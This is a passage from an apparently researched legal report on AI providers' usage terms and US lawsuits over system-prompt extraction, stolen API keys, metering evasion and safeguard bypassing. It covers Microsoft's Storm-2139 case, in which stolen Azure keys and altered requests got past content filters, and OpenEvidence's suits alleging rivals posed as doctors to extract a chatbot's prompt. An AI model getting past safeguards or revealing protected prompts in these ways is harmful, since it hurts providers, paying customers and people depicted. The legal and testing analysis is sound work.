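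The same principle limits what users can claim. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so students couldn't rely on it if OpenAI suspended the tutoring company and the app stopped working before an exam.

A contract can give rights to outsiders if it names them. The clause limiting liability in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other consumer services, gives such rights to OpenAI's suppliers and distributors. A platform's terms could similarly let its model provider enforce the rules on misuse. The provider could then sue a user directly, though suing a student would seldom be worthwhile.

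Customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller pay the seller under another contract, but the provider's rules still apply. Anthropic's policy expressly covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Anthropic (2024)'s separate terms for customers of Google's cloud also banned reverse engineering and building competing products. Databricks, a data platform, reproduces OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its own documentation. A licence agreement from xAI (2025) makes the customer responsible for what its staff and contractors do with the service, and requires it to report any lost or stolen password promptly.

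### What the providers forbid

The table's first column of terms uses the wording of OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026, and its *Prohibition on circumventing Usage Limits* (2026) quotes the same usage-limits clause from that version. OpenAI's agreement for US government agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats the whole list of bans word for word. The Anthropic column combines the Usage Policy with the Commercial Terms. According to ConductAtlas, the policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and the terms date from June 2025.

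| Conduct | OpenAI, business customers | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting system prompts | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban, but no unpermitted access to "confidential or proprietary data" |
| Reverse engineering | Banned, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | Banned, including attempts to discover "underlying components" | Customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" |
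| Bypassing safeguards | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Same wording | No jailbreaking or prompt injection "without prior authorization" |
| Evading limits or payment | No circumventing rate limits or "Usage Limits" | No circumventing "any rate limits or restrictions" | No extra accounts "to avoid detection", and no evading payment |
| Sharing or reselling access | Customers may not "buy, sell, or transfer API keys" | No sharing of credentials or selling of the service | No reselling or proxying "through unauthorized means" |
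| Restricted regions | No access outside supported countries | No use in countries under a US embargo | No access that breaks the Supported Regions Policy |
| Training other models | No competing models, but customers may build private classifiers | No competing models | No AI model without authorisation |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifically bans extracting a system prompt. OpenAI's ban on discovering the "underlying components" of its services might cover ChatGPT's own prompt. It probably doesn't cover the tutor's, because the tutoring company wrote it and OpenAI's agreement treats it as the customer's content. Anthropic's ban on gaining access to proprietary data fits prompt extraction better. Its policy also forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", so breaching the tutor's terms could also breach Anthropic's. A platform that wants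 to forbid extraction should still do so explicitly in its own terms.

The same gap exists for metering. OpenAI defines usage limits as limits on the customer's use of its services. A student who gets fifty questions from a twenty-question plan has evaded the tutoring company's limit but may not have evaded OpenAI's, so the platform has to rely on its own terms.

Both providers treat what a customer sends to the model, including the system prompt, as the customer's confidential information. This gives platforms some protection, but the duty of confidentiality binds only the provider. It ends if the text becomes public through no fault of the provider, for example when a student posts the tutor's prompt online.

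People who publish customised chatbots, called GPTs, in OpenAI's GPT Store have a weaker position than businesses that reach the model through the API. When they share a GPT, they grant its users a licence to copy, distribute and adapt any of its content that appears in its replies, including its instructions. A user who gets a GPT to output its instructions therefore seems to have permission to reuse them. The licence doesn't settle whether the user broke another rule in obtaining the text, but it would make a copyright claim by the builder much harder. Businesses that use the API don't grant their users this licence.

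Anthropic's policy now forbids services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the requests. The rule is similar to the one behind this year's Antigravity bans.

### What happens after a breach

Providers usually act on the account first, because they can do that without going to court. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. ConductAtlas found that warnings and limits were new in the November policy. The policy states that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule, which is sensible because Anthropic's filters can stop innocent requests too.

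OpenAI's business agreement lets it ask a platform to suspend a misbehaving user, and suspend the user itself if the platform is slow. Suspending a single user works only if the platform can tell its users apart. OpenAI can also suspend the whole platform for breaking the agreement, without notice if necessary, but promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the platform has fixed the problem. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses.

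Before ending a contract, both companies normally give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach, but Anthropic may also end a contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason. That is very little time for a platform built entirely on Claude to move to another model, rewrite its prompts and test them on children's questions.

When an OpenAI contract is terminated, a customer that committed to a minimum amount of spending must immediately pay whatever remains of it, unless the customer ended the contract because of OpenAI's breach. If the tutoring company had committed to $120,000 for the year and paid $30,000 when OpenAI terminated the contract, it would owe the other $90,000 at once.

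Consumers lose smaller sums. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* describe prepaid credits as money paid in advance for a service. Under its Terms of Use, OpenAI promises to refund unused prepaid services if it discontinues them, but makes no such promise to people it bans for breaking the rules. Payments are otherwise non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. A banned person can appeal to OpenAI's support team.

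Claims for damages are rarer and more complicated. OpenAI's business agreement generally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, but lifts that exclusion when a customer breaks one of the listed bans. The customer's total liability is still capped at what it paid in the previous 12 months, unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. So the cap would protect a company that carelessly let a student bypass a safeguard, but probably not one that knowingly sold its keys.

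Anthropic's Commercial Terms contain a similar limit, without an exception for misconduct. Read literally, it would stop Anthropic from recovering more than a year's fees from a customer that secretly trains a rival model on Claude's answers. A court or arbitrator might well refuse to apply the limit to fraud. California law, which governs the contract outside Europe, generally doesn't let people exempt themselves from liability for their own fraud.

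The limits don't apply when an outsider sues the provider over something a platform's user did. Under both contracts, the platform must defend the provider and pay the resulting award if its user broke the provider's rules. For a small company, this promise may be the largest financial risk in the agreement.

### Who pays when somebody steals a key

Both contracts put the cost on the customer. Under Anthropic's, "Customer is responsible for fees incurred by its account." Under OpenAI's, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and pays for usage as OpenAI calculates it. Neither contract has an exception for theft, although under both the customer is expected to report a compromised account promptly.

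OpenAI's definitions may count the thief as one of the victim's end users, because that term includes any party that "accesses the Services under Customer's Account". The examples that follow mention people the customer authorised, which suggests a narrower meaning. If the broad reading is right, a thief who generates prohibited material could put the victim in breach of contract and also leave them owing money.

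An OpenAI customer must dispute an invoice in writing within 30 days of the invoice date and pay the undisputed part. A platform that reviews its bills once a quarter could miss the deadline. If it buys through a reseller, it may also have to take up the bill with the reseller that charged it.

A customer might do better if the provider caused the leak, but the limit on damages would still apply. The three developers in Mexico whose Google key ran up $82,000 normally spent $180 a month. Under a limit like OpenAI's, they could claim at most

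12 × $180 = $2,160

unless the provider had been grossly negligent, or they could persuade an arbitrator that they never owed the bill in the first place. The limit is lowest for the small customers who can least afford a theft.

US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. No comparable rule protects the owner of an API key, so a refund normally depends on the provider's goodwill. The provider can still bear the loss. METR, for example, owed nothing after its key was stolen, because its credits had been free.

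Few disputes over stolen keys become public, partly because of the contracts. Both providers send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. OpenAI's business agreement also forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read strictly, this could stop a business from complaining publicly about its bill. The known cases come mostly from people who complained anyway or from security companies that don't name the victims, so they are a poor guide to how often providers forgive a bill.

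Large buyers can negotiate better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US agencies keeps every ban, and the customer is still responsible for activity under its account. But the remedies are much weaker:

- OpenAI can suspend an agency only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and not simply for breaking the agreement.
- The agency doesn't promise to cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI.
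- Unpaid spending commitments don't fall due automatically when the contract ends.
- Disputes follow federal contract law, and OpenAI must keep providing the service while they continue.

OpenAI evidently doesn't consider the harsher remedies essential to protecting its models. A small platform can't demand the same treatment, but a regulator could use the government version as a template for fairer terms.

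### Where contracts stop working

Contracts work best against a known business that wants to keep its account. The tutoring company will follow its provider's rules because losing access would close its app. A reseller working under a false name doesn't have that incentive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that only one of the 17 shadow APIs they identified had a valid company registration in China. A provider can close their accounts, but it would struggle to find anyone to sue. Even if it identified the reseller, it would need a court or arbitrator whose decision it could enforce in the reseller's country.

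Hidden ownership creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* objects to foreign subsidiaries of companies from restricted regions because the parent companies' home countries can legally compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic's contract lets it demand information to verify a customer's identity and use, but customers can still answer dishonestly.

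Many ordinary users don't know which rules apply to them. Anthropic requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not that it runs on Claude, so someone can be subject to Anthropic's Usage Policy without knowing it. The tutor's students are children, and many countries let minors withdraw from contracts that aren't in their interest. A short notice in the app when someone approaches a limit would probably prevent more misuse than another page of terms.

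Some clauses may also conflict with the law. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid reverse engineering "except to the extent this restriction is prohibited by applicable law", and ConductAtlas shows the same exception in the European version. The exception has practical effect in Europe, where a lawful user of a computer program may study how it works regardless of the licence terms. It is unclear whether that right covers asking a chatbot for its instructions, since the user is studying a remote service and a piece of text inside it.

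Consumer law can also limit how a provider closes accounts. Under OpenAI's Usage Policies, as ConductAtlas quotes them, breaking the rules may lead to loss of access or "other penalties", which the policies don't explain. ConductAtlas notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer accessible internal complaint systems and outside dispute resolution. How far those duties apply to a model provider depends on the service, but a vague threat of penalties is hard to reconcile with their purpose.

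### Permission to test

Rules against bypassing safeguards also cover people who do it to find faults. Unless the rules exempt them, researchers who report a leak take more legal risk than anonymous users who exploit it.

Anthropic exempts security research from its ban on hacking if the researcher owns the system, has the owner's authorisation, or works within a disclosure programme or a bug bounty (which pays outsiders for reporting faults). This exemption appears only in the policy's section on computer systems. A different section bans jailbreaking and prompt injection unless Anthropic itself authorises them.

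A security tester hired by the tutoring company may therefore need permission from both the company and Anthropic. The company can let the tester attack its server and probably also try to get past its rule on hints, because that rule is its own. It can't authorise an attempt to make Claude explain how to build a weapon. Researchers in cyber security and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic for access with adjusted safeguards, but those programmes have eligibility criteria and may not suit a student who has noticed something odd in a homework app.

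OpenAI's consumer terms are stricter on automated testing. They forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" and make no exception for research. Yang and colleagues state that their measurements complied with every platform's terms, but they used an automated system to query apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. That is hard to reconcile with the clause unless OpenAI gave permission or reads it narrowly. The clause needs a research exception, because an academic team can't clearly comply with it while measuring a real weakness.

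The vendors also disagreed about whether a prompt leak is a bug. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks medium severity and gave some bounty acknowledgements. Four vendors, including OpenAI, gave no rating. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

OpenAI has a point about the model's general tendency to repeat its input, since no single fix would end it and a bounty could attract thousands of nearly identical reports. The argument is weaker when a leak causes a specific problem that can be fixed. If a recited prompt contains a working API key, the developer can cancel the key in minutes. A vendor could decline to pay for ordinary leaks but still reward reports of exposed secrets and private data. The medium rating at least means someone is assigned to deal with a leak, although Yang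 and colleagues found no standard or effective remedy at any of the six companies.

Researchers also need protection from legal action. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or report people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. It goes further than an exemption from a usage policy, which only means that the researcher hasn't broken that policy. But a safe harbour binds only the company that makes it. If the tutoring company made one, its model provider could still close the researcher's account, and neither company can bind a prosecutor.

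A small platform can still write a useful policy for testers. The tutoring company could allow testers to use their own accounts, ask them to stop as soon as they see another person's data, and give them an address for reports. It could promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows those rules, and ask its provider in advance which tests on the model need separate approval. It should also limit testers' usage, because it pays for their tokens.

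## Lawsuits over extraction and unauthorised access

To sue someone it has no contract with, a company needs a law that applies to everyone. AI companies have sued under several such laws in American courts, mainly in one case about stolen keys and a group of cases about a system prompt.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft's AI security staff discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to create sexualised images of celebrities. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, Microsoft said in May 2025. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had left their keys publicly exposed.

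That December Microsoft filed a sealed lawsuit against ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court released the papers in January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its* (2025). By then the judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*. The seal presumably kept the defendants from moving the site before the seizure.

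After the court papers became public, members of the group began to blame one another. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (27 February 2025) named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. No court has found any of them liable.

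Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. It alleges that members worked around the filters meant to block such images and produced thousands of them. Three of the seven unnamed users in the amended suit apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so the case against them concerns only how they gained access.

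Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants used stolen keys to enter computers open only to authenticated customers |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | They got past the key system and filters that control access to Azure's copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | They supplied tools designed mainly for that purpose |
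| Lanham Act, on trademarks | They generated or distributed harmful images with hidden data naming Microsoft as the source |
| RICO, a law written for organised crime | They ran a joint enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | They interfered with Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | They drained accounts that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

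Damages would be easiest to calculate for the copyright claims, because the law sets them at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each claim, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. RICO would let it recover three times its losses. But collecting from people in Iran or Vietnam would be hard, and the seizure probably hurt the group more than any award would.

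Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia had authority over people abroad. It argued in part that the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the organisations managing those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. If courts accept this argument, the same court will have authority over many foreign resellers.

The case has not produced a reported judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, records a court order to seize the group's domains but no judgment, arrest or charge. The case could end in a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants don't respond. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021). A similar outcome here would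 give Microsoft a lasting order against the defendants, but nobody would have argued against its legal theories.

### OpenEvidence and its competitors

OpenEvidence, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical research. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie. It claimed theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of its terms of use and unfair competition.

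OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and made dozens of attempts to get the company's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence accepts that companies test each other's products, which it compares to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, but it likens extracting the prompt to sneaking onto the rival's premises for the recipe. It admitted that it didn't know how much Pathway had obtained.

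Pathway answered that it had obtained nothing. According to Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the case rested on one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Mullie had used his real name, and as a Canadian doctor he had no American identification number to enter. Pathway also accused an OpenEvidence engineer of posing as a doctor to get into Pathway's service. It cited Anthropic's published prompts to argue that a prompt isn't automatically a secret.

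The suit ended before any court ruled on the merits. Doximity, a larger medical technology company, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. In October, OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. It planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement whose terms weren't immediately available (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

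The Doximity suit has gone furthest. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to manipulate its model, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*. Doximity replied that its rival was using the courts to stifle competition. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims. Over the winter of 2025–26 Judge Richard Stearns let its claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims for false advertising and defamation, Bloomberg Law reported. Letting a claim go ahead means only that the allegations could support it if true. None of the three suits produced a decision on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

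### Which laws fit which conduct

Trade-secret, computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law each protect something different, so their usefulness depends on what the user did. The ratings below are rough because courts have decided few cases about AI platforms.

| Law | Extracting a prompt | Using a stolen key | Evading a meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Possible, if the platform guarded the prompt and the user obtained it by deceit | Poor fit, unless the thief also takes secret material | Doesn't apply |
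| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak against an ordinary user, stronger against one who lied to get in | Strong | Usually weak |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Weak if only an instruction protects the prompt | Disputed | Weak |

### Trade secrets and improper means

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law, a company has to show that:

1. it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret;
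2. the information is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means;
3. the defendant acquired it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had used improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent after such conduct;
4. the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for an online platform.

Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, so a rival can lawfully imitate the algebra tutor by studying its answers, though it may still be breaking the tutor's terms of use. If the rival pretends to be a school to get an account, it has misrepresented itself, and the tutoring company has a better case.

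A student who uses their own name but tricks the model into revealing its system prompt is harder to classify, because they have deceived only the model. It is unsettled whether deceiving a model counts as misrepresentation. If it doesn't, the student has probably only reverse engineered the product.

Pathway also argued that a failed attempt isn't enough to support a claim, since the Act defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. That is right for claims for damages, but courts can also issue an order to prevent threatened misappropriation. A platform that catches someone mid-attempt could ask for one, although blocking the account would be quicker and cheaper.

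Trade-secret law is of little use against direct provider access or metering manipulation, because someone who uses a stolen key or gets past a meter takes computing time rather than knowledge.

### Whether a prompt that leaks can be a secret

Bloomberg Law reported that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the Pathway suit. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) raised the central question of whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify for protection.

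There is a good argument that system prompts can't be trade secrets if users can extract them. Most of the apps that Yang and colleagues tested revealed their prompts, and information that people can get by asking looks readily ascertainable. Gershenson and Pope (2026) observe in *Trade Secrets 2026* that any user with an account can now get proprietary information by requesting it. A defendant could also cite OWASP's advice that developers should assume outsiders can discover their prompts. A platform that knows its model reveals its prompt, and relies on one sentence telling it not to, will struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret.

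However, trade secret law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. Gershenson and Pope explain that early plaintiffs compare prompts to ordinary software, whose source code can remain a trade secret after the company distributes the finished program. The leak rate across app stores is also weak evidence about one company's prompt, which may run on a model that resists extraction. If people can get the prompt only by lying about who they are, they aren't getting it by proper means.

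The comparison with software helps only some platforms. Recovering source code from a finished program takes skill and time, whereas models reveal many system prompts in a single reply. A court might reasonably protect a prompt that is about as hard to recover as source code and refuse to protect one that the model reveals to anyone.

The company that sues has to prove that the defendant got the prompt, but the more easily the defendant got it, the weaker the claim that it was secret. If OpenEvidence's chatbot refused every request, as Pathway says, that would be good evidence of reasonable protection, but it would also mean that Pathway took nothing. The strongest case would involve a well-guarded prompt that the defendant obtained only through long effort or a false identity.

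A company must also describe its secret clearly enough for a court to separate it from common knowledge. Pathway complained that OpenEvidence had relied on metaphors such as "crown jewel" and hadn't shown its prompt to the court, even under seal. The tutoring company couldn't claim its rule about giving one hint at a time, because any student notices it within minutes, but it might be able to claim a set of teaching examples that shape the replies and never appear in them.

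### Access without authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information. Microsoft used a separate part of the Act, which covers unauthorised access that causes damage and loss. A company that sues usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

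This law applies well to stolen keys. Azure requires users to authenticate as customers, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants did so with other people's credentials. Microsoft counts its investigation costs and the value of the stolen services as losses. Customers who lose money when someone steals their keys can also sue, but they first have to find the thief.

Extraction is harder to treat as unauthorised access because the user is only typing text into the service, as everyone is invited to do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. OpenEvidence could argue that the system prompt is off limits, but no login or other barrier separates it from the conversation, and telling a model to keep it private is closer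 to a request than to an access control.

Pathway also relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court found that the concept of unauthorised access hardly applies to pages open to the public. OpenEvidence let anyone ask a limited number of questions without registering, which weakened its claim. A shop with a support chatbot open to all visitors has the same problem, while a service that requires a login and checks who its users are has a stronger claim against people who lie to get in.

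A student who evades the tutor's daily limit usually has a valid account and has used it too much. The same appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. But Facebook won part of that case because Power Ventures kept returning after Facebook told it to stop. OpenEvidence likewise alleged that Pathway came back after receiving a demand to stop. A platform should therefore send a repeat offender a clear notice withdrawing permission, and keep a copy.

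The $5,000 threshold also rules out suits against most individual users. If a question that needs a lot of reasoning costs about 9 cents, a student would have to ask more than 55,000 extra questions in a year to reach it. Even then, the student could argue that unpaid usage isn't the kind of loss the Act covers, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* described the Act's definition of loss as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files.

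### Getting past a protective measure

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A plaintiff must identify a protected work, a measure that controls access to it and an act that avoided or disabled the measure. Courts disagree about whether the act must also be connected to copyright infringement. A separate ban covers supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention, which lets Microsoft pursue tool makers who may never have sent a request.

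A long, original system prompt might qualify as a copyrighted work, so the harder question is whether a technological measure controls access to it. In December 2025, a judge ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis hadn't shown that the instructions in its websites telling bots not to copy them were such a measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The ruling suggests that an instruction isn't enough. A sentence telling a model not to reveal its prompt is similar, although a model, unlike a notice to bots, will sometimes refuse.

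The US Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024, when it considered whether researchers who test AI systems needed an exemption from the DMCA. It concluded that the DMCA's ban on circumvention didn't prevent them from trying to get around a model's safeguards through prompting. According to Pathway's lawyers, this was because hostile prompts are technically no different from ordinary ones. The Office's view doesn't bind courts, but it offers some reassurance to researchers who study extraction and jailbreaks.

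A filter that detects and blocks extraction attempts has a better chance of counting as a protective measure. In 2026 a court mostly refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against SerpApi, which sells a data-scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity. The court found that bot-detection systems can control access even when human visitors can see the same content, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). By that reasoning, a platform might rely on a reply filter even if its prompt sometimes leaks. However, Pathway cited an older ruling that the DMCA doesn't cover a measure that blocks one route and leaves another open.

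Microsoft's claim over stolen API keys treats its Azure software as the copyrighted work and the keys as the access control. But some courts, including a federal judge in Massachusetts in 2024, have held that entering a genuine password without permission isn't circumvention, because the access control works as its owner intended. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants' software altered requests and got past content filters, so its claim doesn't depend only on the keys. If the court accepts the Copyright Office's reasoning about prompts, the altered requests will matter more than the filters.

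Meter abuse hardly fits the DMCA, because a daily limit controls how much a student uses the tutor, and the answers the student gains aren't normally the platform's copyrighted works. The platform's terms of use are usually a better basis for a claim, provided that students had to accept them. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms were unenforceable because unregistered visitors never had to click to agree.

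### Criminal charges

Public prosecutions for stealing or reselling access to AI models are hard to find. When Microsoft named the four defendants in February 2025, it said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two other people it had identified, one in Illinois and one in Florida, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for a similar reason. Prosecutors can keep charges sealed, so there may be investigations that aren't public.

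American prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA and for the offences behind Microsoft's racketeering claim. One of those offences, access-device fraud, covers anyone who knowingly uses stolen credentials to obtain things worth $1,000 or more within a year. The thief in Google's eight-hour case spent roughly $1 million, far above that threshold.

The practical obstacles are larger. The people involved use aliases and often work across several countries, some of which, such as Iran, have no extradition treaty with the United States. The owner of the key, the model provider and the companies that host the reseller's servers each hold part of the evidence. Victims may prefer not to publicise a theft, especially if the provider has forgiven the bill. Prosecutors also have to prove intent, which would be difficult against customers who thought they were buying an ordinary discount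 subscription.

Civil suits avoid some of these difficulties. A company can sue people it can't name, get a court order to seize a website within weeks, and win by default if the defendants don't appear. A civil suit can't send anyone to prison, but a criminal case can follow. In November 2024 Microsoft announced that it had seized 240 domains from a phishing service known as Fake ONNX, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. The people behind Storm-2139 could also face prison if the authorities where they live take up the case.
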